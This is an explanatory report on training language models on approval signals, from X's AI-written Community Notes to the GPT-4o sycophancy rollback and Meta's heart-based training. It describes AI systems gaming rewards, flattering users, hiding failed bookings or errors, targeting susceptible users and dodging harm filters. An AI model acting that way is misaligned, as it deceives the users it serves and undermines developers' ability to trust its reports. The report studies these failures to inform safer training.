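The AI's main weakness was writing notes on posts that didn't need them. When raters had reservations about a note, 37% said the AI's note wasn't needed, compared with 26% for human notes. The R Street Institute found the same complaint across AI writers. One AI writer correctly identified where a meme character came from, but the post was only making a joke.

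Since February 2026, X has also let volunteers suggest changes to an AI's draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that detailed feedback improved the text and that revised versions scored higher than first drafts. But only 1.8% of these collaborative notes became visible, compared with 14.1% of other AI-written notes and 9.0% of human ones. Each revision needed a new round of ratings, but only 41% of the people who rated a first version rated the second, and half of the collaborative notes had five raters or fewer.

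### Training a writer on agreement

Li, De and colleagues, some of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed training AI writers directly on the ratings, a method they call *reinforcement learning from community feedback*. It differs from ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback mainly in its reward, which is an estimate of a draft note's general helpfulness. The reward model predicts how various types of people would rate the note, and the system combines these predictions into the estimate.

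The ordinary method often relies on a small group of paid raters and rewards whatever that group prefers. Here, a draft that one camp likes and the other dislikes gets a low score, as note A did, so a writer can't raise the score much by becoming more partisan.

The model can still learn to write notes that please both sides but are less accurate. Suppose a post says that a supplement cures migraines, and the only evidence is a small trial that found a slight benefit. One draft note says that the evidence is weak and the benefit slight. Another says flatly, and wrongly, that the supplement does nothing. If simulated raters on both sides give the careful draft 0.65 and the blunt one 0.75, subtracting an overall mean of 0.2 gives rewards of 0.45 and 0.55, so training favours the blunt draft.

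The viewpoint term can't prevent this because it removes only approval that differs between the two camps. When both camps make the same mistake, their approval raises the note's general helpfulness score just as real usefulness would.

Li and colleagues call this "helpfulness hacking", a form of the reward hacking that also occurs in chatbots. They expect the risk to grow as language models get better at assembling evidence for almost any claim. They also worry that writers will converge on a bland, inoffensive style, so they suggest an extra reward for new approaches. That might make notes more varied but wouldn't make them more accurate.

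A more direct remedy is to check accuracy before counting approval. In Wu and colleagues' evaluation, a note's helpfulness counts only if the note cites relevant evidence and represents it correctly. If this evaluation were used as a reward, the blunt draft would get no reward as long as the checker noticed that the trial contradicted it. However, the checker is a language model, so a writer could learn to exploit its mistakes. Li and colleagues suggest helping the human raters too, for example by having one AI criticise a note while another defends it.

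X already uses part of this approach. Its own AI system, the Community Writer, wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of visible ones in June 2026. One of its two writing models is a version of Grok, the language model behind X's chatbot, with extra training based on what people had previously found helpful. Miller and colleagues only outline this training, so it may not involve reinforcement learning.

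The rest of the system also favours notes that raters are likely to approve. One model predicts which posts will get a helpful note. Another chooses the best of up to three drafts from each writing model, and others reject drafts that seem likely to fail. After a note is submitted, another model checks its ratings every minute and can delete it after only three ratings if the model predicts with high confidence that the note won't succeed.

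Early deletion makes good use of volunteers' time, since the Community Writer produced 52% of visible notes with 22% of all ratings. But a deleted note can't recover from a bad start, like the one an Amazon review gets when a few early votes push it out of sight.

X's limits on AI writers add to the pressure. They depend on a writer's *hit rate*:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rated unhelpful) ÷ all notes

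The calculation leaves out notes with too few ratings for a verdict. A writer with a hit rate of 10% can publish 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can publish 500. The formula has no separate measure of accuracy. The Community Writer checks sources for posts with images or video, but X doesn't require other writers to do the same.

### Community notes for the whole web

*Design Sketches* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes "community notes for everything", which would extend the idea beyond X to any website. A browser would show a small card of context beside a questionable claim. AI would write the cards, and *classifiers*, models that sort items into categories, would predict which cards a large consensus of readers would find helpful. Readers' real reactions would then test the predictions, but a card could appear before anyone had rated it.

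This would remove much of the delay that limits notes on X. Forethought estimates that covering a tweet-length text would cost 1 to 10 cents, which is little for one with thousands of readers. It expects adoption and trust to be harder problems than cost.

The proposal depends on how well classifiers can predict consensus, and X's experience suggests that they aren't yet good enough to replace raters. The Community Writer's first filter discarded 83% of posts in the largest list available to AI writers, including about a quarter of those where a human-written note succeeded. Of the posts on which the system submitted a note after all its checks, only about one in ten got a note that volunteers approved. Many of the other notes had too few ratings, so they weren't necessarily bad. But a browser that relied on similar predictions would show many notes that no mixed group of readers had approved.

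The results also depend on whose consensus the classifier predicts. Forethought wants the predictions to account for where a text appears, and so for who is likely to read it. On a website whose visitors mostly share one view, a classifier that predicts their consensus could hide a correction they would dislike. To keep the benefit of X's rule, the system would need ratings from people with other views, including some who never visit the site.

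### Why it suits public claims better

Li and colleagues hope that community notes will preserve some common ground as personal AI assistants tailor more of what people read. Notes suit this purpose because many people see the same public claim, and a correction that opposing readers find helpful is less likely to be partisan.

A personal assistant has a different task. Suppose a designer scored the morning cards with X's formula, and raters divided mainly into people who drive to work and people who don't. Drivers rate the road-closure warning 1 and everyone else rates it 0. Its general helpfulness is 0.30, the same as note A's, so the system withholds it even from drivers. A flattering card that both groups rate 0.7 scores 0.50 and appears.

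The designer could instead predict each person's rating, including the viewpoint term, and show the warning to drivers. But X's formula does not distinguish different needs from different loyalties, so including that term would also bring back people's approval of their own side, which the formula removes. Some cards, such as a reminder about one person's medical appointment, have only one reader, so no opposing group can rate them.

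## 2022 to 2024: experiments that trained language models on approval

Most chatbot answers have only one reader, who may approve of an answer because it is useful or just because it agrees with them. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers studied what language models learn when they are rewarded for approval. Some models agreed with people's mistakes. Others learned to leave out information that would have lowered their ratings, such as a failed booking or a known risk.

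### Pairs of answers and single thumbs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relied on paid raters, who read two answers to the same question and picked the better one. The reward model learns scores whose difference predicts the raters' choice:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A one-point lead means A should win 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means 88%. When the language model then trains to raise these scores, a penalty stops it from drifting too far from the original model. Without the penalty, it might produce ungrammatical text that scores well.

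A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating doesn't fit this formula, because the user saw only one answer and nobody knows whether they would have preferred another. An engineer could pair a liked answer to one question with a disliked answer to a different question, but the ratings may differ only because the first question was easier.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a method for single labels called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. Its name comes from two psychologists who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO needs only a list of answers labelled good or bad. For each one, training takes four steps:

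1. Compare how likely the model is to write this answer with how likely a frozen earlier copy is. The logarithm of the ratio is the answer's implied reward, r.
2. Estimate a reference point, z, which measures how far the model has drifted from the copy in general. In practice, KTO estimates z by matching questions with answers to other questions.
3. Calculate the answer's value, which is σ(β(r − z)) for a good answer and σ(β(z − r)) for a bad one. Here σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the formula for pairs, and β sets how quickly it flattens.
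4. Adjust the model's weights to raise the value.

If β is 1 and the model has become twice as likely to write an answer that a user liked, r is 0.69. When z is 0, the value rises from 0.50 to 0.67. But if the model has also become twice as likely to give mismatched answers, z is also 0.69 and the value stays at 0.50. The model can therefore raise the value only by learning what was good about this particular answer.

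Because the curve flattens at both ends, answers with an extreme implied reward hardly affect training. This protects the model from mistaken taps, but it can also keep the model from learning difficult examples that users labelled correctly.

KTO can also handle unequal numbers of good and bad labels. If there are ten bad examples for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good example 10 to 15 times as much weight as each bad one. These weights don't correct for nonresponse, because a user who gives no feedback leaves no example to weight.

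In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion weights, KTO did as well as or better than direct preference optimisation, which needs pairs of answers. KTO still did better on one 7-billion-weight model after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. In another test, KTO learned from only one answer per question, which cut the data by 72%. Its answers beat a reference answer 63% of the time, compared with 60% for direct preference optimisation, a difference within the margin of error.

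Most of these labels came from datasets of comparisons, with the winner marked good and the loser marked bad. The experiments therefore show that a model can learn from single labels, but leave open whether users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are good labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO by default favours the majority when people disagree about an answer.

### How much raters reward agreement

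In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time. When a user suggested a wrong answer, even hesitantly, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a dataset published by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A statistical model then predicted the rater's choice from these features with 71% accuracy. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors. But raters also preferred truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

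Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. They had it score persuasive answers that agreed with each misconception and answers that corrected it. The agreeing answer scored higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time.

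The 95% figure probably overstates how much the reward model favours agreement, because the bare corrections were also less informative. The 45% figure is a fairer comparison, although each agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts and so more persuasive than usual. Human raters also chose agreeing answers more often as the misconceptions got harder. The raters didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so persuasive writing probably misled them more than flattery did. A user who already believes the misconception may be even easier to convince.

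Training against this reward model had mixed effects. The researchers first used *best-of-N* selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. As N rose to 32, the selected answers contained more biased feedback, such as praise for a poem because the user liked it, but they matched the user's wrong answers less often and repeated fewer of the user's mistakes. Both biased feedback and repeated mistakes increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, though some sycophancy was present before it began.

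### The Starling exception

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, found a reward model that didn't encourage biased feedback. They asked for comments on poems while saying the user liked or disliked them. Starling-LM, a language model trained against the Starling reward model, gave more positive comments than its neutral ones on 70% of the poems the user liked and 7% of those the user disliked.

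This gap is large, but the model had been almost as sycophantic before reinforcement learning. When the researchers used best-of-N selection, the gap shrank as N increased with the Starling reward model but grew with another reward model, UltraRM.

Papadatos and Freedman suggest two explanations. Starling learned only from comparisons made by an AI, while UltraRM also learned from human ones, so Starling may have picked up less human bias. But the AI that supplied the comparisons was itself sycophantic. Starling was also smaller than UltraRM, and may have been too small to learn a preference for agreement. Because the two reward models differ in both data and size, comparing them can't establish which explanation is right.

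Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain mathematically how the same kind of training can have opposite effects. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, the new chance of each answer is proportional to

old chance × e^(pressure × reward)

where the pressure is higher when the drift penalty is weaker. Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. If the reward model gives agreement one point more than correction, training with a pressure of 1 raises agreement to 40%, and a pressure of 2 raises it to 65%. If agreement instead scores one point less, a pressure of 1 lowers it to 8%.

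Whether training makes a language model more or less sycophantic therefore depends on whether the reward model favours agreement with false claims. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, reward models often did, and the language models' behaviour shifted in every set-up tested. They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to prevent training from making the model more sycophantic. Papadatos and Freedman instead trained a classifier to detect signs of sycophancy inside the reward model, and subtracted the classifier's score from the reward. This reduced biased feedback with both Starling and UltraRM. Either penalty must distinguish false claims from true ones, or it will also discourage the model from agreeing with users who are right.

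### What newer studies changed

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, made this distinction when they revisited the human ratings. They used an AI grader to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Their three datasets included the Anthropic one that Sharma and colleagues had used. In each dataset, the most common result was that the preferred and rejected answers were equally agreeable:

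| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right, which weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter, though the problem remains. On false claims about morality or relationships in Chatbot Arena, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 23.4 percentage points more often than the rejected answer was. The difference was 3.4 points in Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, the rejected answer was the more agreeable one more often, by 2.3 points.

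Chatbot Arena is a public website where people choose between two answers to their own questions. Anthropic paid its raters to imagine that they were the user, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to study differences in values. Arena's voters are the most similar to people who click thumbs up or down in a product, so their stronger preference for agreement on these false claims is a reason to be cautious about user feedback. However, the datasets also contain different questions, which may explain some of the difference.

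Sycophancy also has sources other than ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from raw to released, on multiple-choice questions. Even the raw models moved towards a wrong answer when the prompt endorsed it, and they moved further when the claim came from a professor rather than an unreliable source.

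Raw models rarely abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. Every later version did so more often, including some that had only learned to imitate example answers. Training on ratings may make this habit worse, but Yao and colleagues' results suggest that a model can acquire it before any preference training.

### When the rater sees only part of the work

A rater may also approve of a bad result because the assistant has hidden the evidence. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analysed this using an assistant that installs software and a rater who sees only its log.

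In a simplified version with invented numbers, the installation succeeds half the time. A success is worth 10 points to the user. A failure is worth −6 if the user sees an error message and −8 if the message is hidden, because the user then discovers the problem later. The assistant can also do nothing, which is worth 0.

Successes always appear in the log. A hidden failure leaves the log empty, just as if the assistant had done nothing. If a rater who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure, and a failure is worth −8 points, the rater values the empty log at 0.2 × −8 = −1.6 points.

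| | Try and show errors | Try and hide errors | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average true value | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average value to the rater | 2.0 | 4.2 | −1.6 |

Hiding errors gets the best ratings, even though showing them is best for the user. With each hidden failure, the user loses 8 points and the assistant loses only 1.6. In this example, training would favour showing errors only if the rater thought that more than 75% of empty logs concealed a failure.

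Raters can also be too suspicious. If they assume that a quiet assistant has done nothing, training can reward the assistant for filling the log with details the user doesn't want. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

They call the first behaviour *deceptive inflation* and the second *overjustification*. They prove that if training on such ratings produces a policy that is worse for the user than the best one, the policy must show at least one of these behaviours. The proof assumes that the same events always look the same to the rater. It also assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more ratings of the same kind would not solve the problem.

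The problem also affects product feedback, because users who rate a chatbot's answer usually haven't seen all the web pages it read. A chatbot that leaves out a page that conflicts with its answer can get the same thumbs-up as one that found no such page.

As a partial remedy, Lang and colleagues tried telling the learning algorithm what the rater could see and believed. In four small simulations, ordinary training never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it in three. However, the designer must know the rater's beliefs, which is unrealistic for millions of users. Ratings of successful installations also can't show how much the user objects to hidden errors, because a success looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Raters could inspect the full record in some cases, or judge later, once hidden failures have become apparent.

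### A disputed test on human raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on approval makes errors harder for people to detect. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one based on judgements from this task and one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the reward depended on passing two very simple tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

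The raters then judged work from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 people had three minutes per answer. For the programs, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
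| Wrong work accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong work accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The models' work was barely more accurate after training. Raters spent at least as much time on it as before, so carelessness doesn't explain their mistakes. The question-answering model got better at inventing evidence and at picking passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, and faulty ones passed the raters' own tests more often. In one example, the program written after training passed only 27% of the full tests, while the one written before training passed 58% but had a more obvious fault.

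Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code behind these results and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. After correcting one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. Their findings cast doubt on what would otherwise be strong evidence that ordinary training on approval teaches models to mislead people.

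Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups, so they haven't shown that the effect never occurs. But Wen and colleagues' percentages are no longer reliable estimates of what normal training does. At most, they are evidence that people can miss the faults of a model that has learned to exploit a badly designed reward.

### Training on simulated thumbs

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the feedback instead comes from the user the model is talking to. They used other language models to play the users, for ethical and practical reasons.

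They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already had safety training, and repeated this cycle:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, who have a wide range of backgrounds and requests.
2. The simulated users judge the conversations.
3. Especially good conversations get a thumbs-up label, and especially bad ones get a thumbs-down.
4. KTO trains the chatbot on these labels, and the new version starts the next round.

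Each round uses conversations from the latest version, so if a slightly more flattering reply gets better ratings, the next version can produce more replies like it and then go further. The researchers built four settings in which harmful replies could earn approval:

| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | A user wants to do something harmful, such as return to drugs | To encourage it and stop discussing the consequences |
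| Booking | A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails out of sight | To claim success, ignore the error or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
| Politics | A user's question reveals a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme opinions |

The chatbot had behaved well in most cases at the start, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme.

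In several of these cases, the chatbot fails by choosing the wrong information to include. In the booking setting, it leaves out the most important fact, that the booking failed, because users who learn of the error tend to give bad ratings. In the advice setting, it can influence a decision by mentioning an option's attractions but not its risks. Nothing it says need be false, so checking each sentence for accuracy wouldn't catch the omission. As with Lang and colleagues' hidden error, the user gives the rating before discovering what is missing.

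### Harming two users in a hundred

In the first experiments, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. That is unlikely in real therapy conversations, where many people would object, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. Some had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and these users rewarded it for encouraging them. The others rewarded sound advice.

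When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot still learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so even when nobody told it directly that these users were gullible.

A simple calculation shows why this earns the most reward. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and the other two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98 approvals, and encouraging everyone earns two, but giving each group what it approves of earns all 100. In an A/B test, the harmful version would look like a small improvement, because approval would rise from 98% to 100%.

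Paid raters are less exposed to this because the chatbot usually has no information about them. It can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but not which rater is susceptible. A personal assistant has far more information about its user and needs some of it to be useful.

Newer models also respond to information about the user, even without this kind of training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, and placing a matching user profile just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This shows that personal information can make an assistant less likely to correct its user, though it doesn't show that the models target vulnerable people.

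### Remedies that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into every round. Even when these made up three quarters of the training data, harmful behaviour in the therapy setting barely fell. The chatbot still scored better on standard safety tests, which could have given its developers false confidence.

The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried giving it a general instruction, a list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced the harm, but none worked well in every setting. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed many of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through.

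In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The chatbot instead learned to discourage users from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather. This avoided the bad rating for admitting the error and was harder for the filter to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found nothing wrong with the trained chatbots. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbots scored the same as before training, because the tests didn't include the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour. Developers would be more likely to find it by inspecting training conversations, although the AI judges also missed many of the subtler cases there.

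Replacing users with an AI judge can introduce a similar bias, even when the judge's scoring instructions are well meant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model for 1,000 steps with scoring instructions that emphasised values such as empathy and supportiveness. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 percentage points higher than with instructions that played these values down. The researchers had chosen values likely to increase it, and randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others, so the result does not show that well-meant instructions usually encourage sycophancy.

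### What simulated users can and cannot show

The experiments by Williams and colleagues are good evidence that a model can learn to exploit bad feedback, even when it comes from very few users. They don't measure how many real users give such feedback, because the researchers instructed simulated users to reward harmful behaviour in certain situations. The researchers also describe the advice setting as unrealistic, since users who made the harmful choice always had a good experience.

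Real feedback is also much scarcer. If people rated 2% of conversations, as in Nam and colleagues' study of Google developers, a susceptible 2% of users would supply only one rating per 2,500 conversations. That might be too few ratings for a small service to learn from, but a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users would still collect many.

The conversations lasted only one or two turns. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was unstable and produced no clear increase in harm, so the experiments provide little evidence about influence that builds up over months. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion weights, so it wasn't limited to Llama. All of these models are far weaker than the assistants of 2026, which might recognise harmful requests more reliably but might also be better at working out what pleases each user.

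Williams and colleagues cited Wen and colleagues' experiment as supporting evidence from real people. That evidence is now much weaker, partly because of the later critique that Carroll co-wrote. Better evidence about real users came from deployed products, including the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 for being too flattering.

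## 2025: user reactions as a reward in ChatGPT and Meta AI

In 2025, OpenAI and Meta described training chatbots on the reactions of real users. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. Meta trained versions of its assistant, Meta AI, to get more heart emojis, and measured the effect on their helpfulness and safety.

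### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update to ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

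OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, for qualities such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

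Besides adding thumbs ratings as a reward, the update changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. Neither of OpenAI's explanations includes an experiment that removed one change at a time, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings.

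It is also unclear how new the practice was. OpenAI first described thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but its second explanation described them as an additional reward introduced by the update. OpenAI may have used the ratings differently before the update, for example to choose answers for the model to imitate.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated test results were generally good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts who test each new model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users seemed to like it, despite the experts' unease, and later called this the wrong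 decision.

The A/B test was a weak safeguard because its measures included thumbs ratings. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-up should do well on that measure, even if it earns them by flattery. When Christakopoulou and colleagues tested their satisfaction reward, they also checked likes and dismissals, which the reward did not use. OpenAI's test included side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, but flattery can improve those too.

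OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave, already had a rule against sycophancy. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* had reported on an expanded version of the document in February 2025, with a headline about making ChatGPT less sycophantic. But the release process in April did not include a test for sycophancy.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add such tests and to give more weight to testing by hand, but it did not promise to stop using thumbs as a reward. Problems with a model's behaviour could now block a release even if the A/B results were good. OpenAI also planned a trial phase for volunteers, and said it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. In its first explanation, it had promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

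### How a small weight changes the winner

An invented sum shows how a modest extra reward can have this effect. Suppose a model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.80 on the main reward and 0.40 on predicted thumbs, and the flattering one scores 0.70 and 0.90. If the thumbs have a weight of *w*, the totals are:

candid = 0.80 + 0.40*w*

flattering = 0.70 + 0.90*w*

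The candid answer scores 0.10 higher on the main reward and 0.50 lower on thumbs, so the flattering answer has the higher combined score once *w* exceeds 0.10 ÷ 0.50 = 0.2. This small weight is enough because the two answers differ five times as much on thumbs as on the main reward. A designer therefore needs to know how widely each score varies as well as its weight.

With the same numbers, two changes can be harmless separately and harmful together. Suppose one change gives thumbs feedback a weight of 0.15, and another halves the weight of the main reward.

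| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Thumbs added at 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.835 |
| Main reward halved | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Both changes | 0.46 | 0.485 |

The candid answer scores higher in the first three rows and lower in the last, so a team that tested each change separately would have approved both. OpenAI said that its changes looked good individually, which fits this pattern, but it has not published the weights or scores that would confirm it.

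### Meta's case for listening to users

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment at Meta in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. They criticise the usual training method for teaching a chatbot to please paid raters, who follow guidelines written by researchers, rather than its users, who have their own goals, circumstances and values.

This objection is reasonable. A paid rater who reads advice about a stranger's quarrel with their sister cannot tell whether the advice suits the situation. The experiments in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* also support Meta's case. In real conversations, a large model fixed the problem users had complained about in 70% of cases without seeing the complaint and in 89% after seeing it. A small model's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

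The AI that judged these fixes agreed only weakly with a human check, so the percentages are rough. Its judgements were much more reliable in a second test, where the researchers had planted the errors. Simulated complaints helped there too, raising the large model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the small one's from 43% to 78%. However, unlike a heart or a thumb, a written complaint can explain what is wrong with an answer.

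Meta AI users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. To check the last requirement, they tested whether the reactions people gave on their first day were associated with whether those people were still using Meta AI between days 8 and 14, adjusting for the number of prompts sent and images requested.

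A rise of 10 percentage points in a person's share of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. Meta chose hearts because they had the strongest positive association.

The link is still small. If half of new users normally stay, their odds are 1 to 1, and raising the odds by 8% means that 51.9% stay. The link also doesn't show that hearts cause people to stay. Someone who likes the chatbot on the first day is likely both to give hearts and to come back, and a model that gets more hearts from that person may not make them more likely to stay.

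### One heart per thousand replies

Users give a heart to only about 0.1% of Meta AI's replies. Han and colleagues therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 10% of the replies had hearts. Each example contained the reply, the prompt before it and up to ten turns of the conversation. They trained a reward model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, to predict whether the reply had received a heart.

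Every reply without a heart counted as a 0, so a lack of reaction was treated as negative feedback. If someone asks for a train time, gets the right one and leaves without reacting, that 0 helps train the reward model to give such answers a low score.

When Han and colleagues tested the reward model on new conversations, 85% of the time it scored a reply with a heart higher than one without. It may have done this partly by recognising the type of conversation, since people gave hearts mostly when they were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing, and often as they were finishing a conversation. Training the chatbot involves a harder task, because the reward model has to pick the best of several replies to the same prompt.

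Han and colleagues examined this problem with a public Anthropic dataset of paired answers. They kept a random answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the full pairs, and the gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples. This is encouraging, but the random selection meant that good and bad answers followed similar questions. Hearts aren't balanced in this way, because some conversations attract far more of them than others.

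The reward model was very good at predicting how whole chatbots would compare on hearts. The researchers had it score the replies of ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts Meta had measured in A/B tests of those versions. Meta could therefore use the scores, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to spot a version that users would like less before releasing it.

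None of those ten versions had been trained using this reward model, so the high correlation does not rule out reward hacking. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, so the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style. It tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react with a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering unsafe examples out of the training data made little difference, so Meta relied on a separate safety reward to counter this tendency.

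### "Bye! Sending Love!"

Meta then trained three versions of a larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters. The reward for all three gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3, and only the weight on hearts differed. For each prompt, the model wrote four replies and learned from the one with the highest score, with the usual drift penalty.

The method treated helpfulness, safety and hearts as separate tasks, each with its own reward model and set of prompts, rather than adding up the scores for each reply as in the invented sum. The helpfulness prompts included reasoning problems, the safety prompts were designed to provoke harmful replies, and the prompts for hearts came from real use of Meta AI. Han and colleagues found it important to match the prompts to the reward model, but this meant that a reply to a hearts prompt could score well without being helpful.

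In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users. The helpfulness and safety results in the table come from separate tests.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Unnecessary refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
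| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The training clearly increased hearts. The uncertainty range for the increase is 19% to 37% for the aggressive version and just under 1% to 19% for the moderate version, so the moderate version's gain could be very small. Both ranges are calculated as if every prompt were independent. They should be wider, because one enthusiastic user can send many prompts and give many hearts.

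The paper's introduction is too generous in describing the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The aggressive version's helpfulness score fell by 16%, and both versions trained on hearts broke safety rules slightly more often than the baseline. But the 16% figure overstates the loss, because only differences between these scores are meaningful. By the usual formula for comparing two answers, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, and the moderate version's gap of 0.07 means they would prefer it about 52% of the time.

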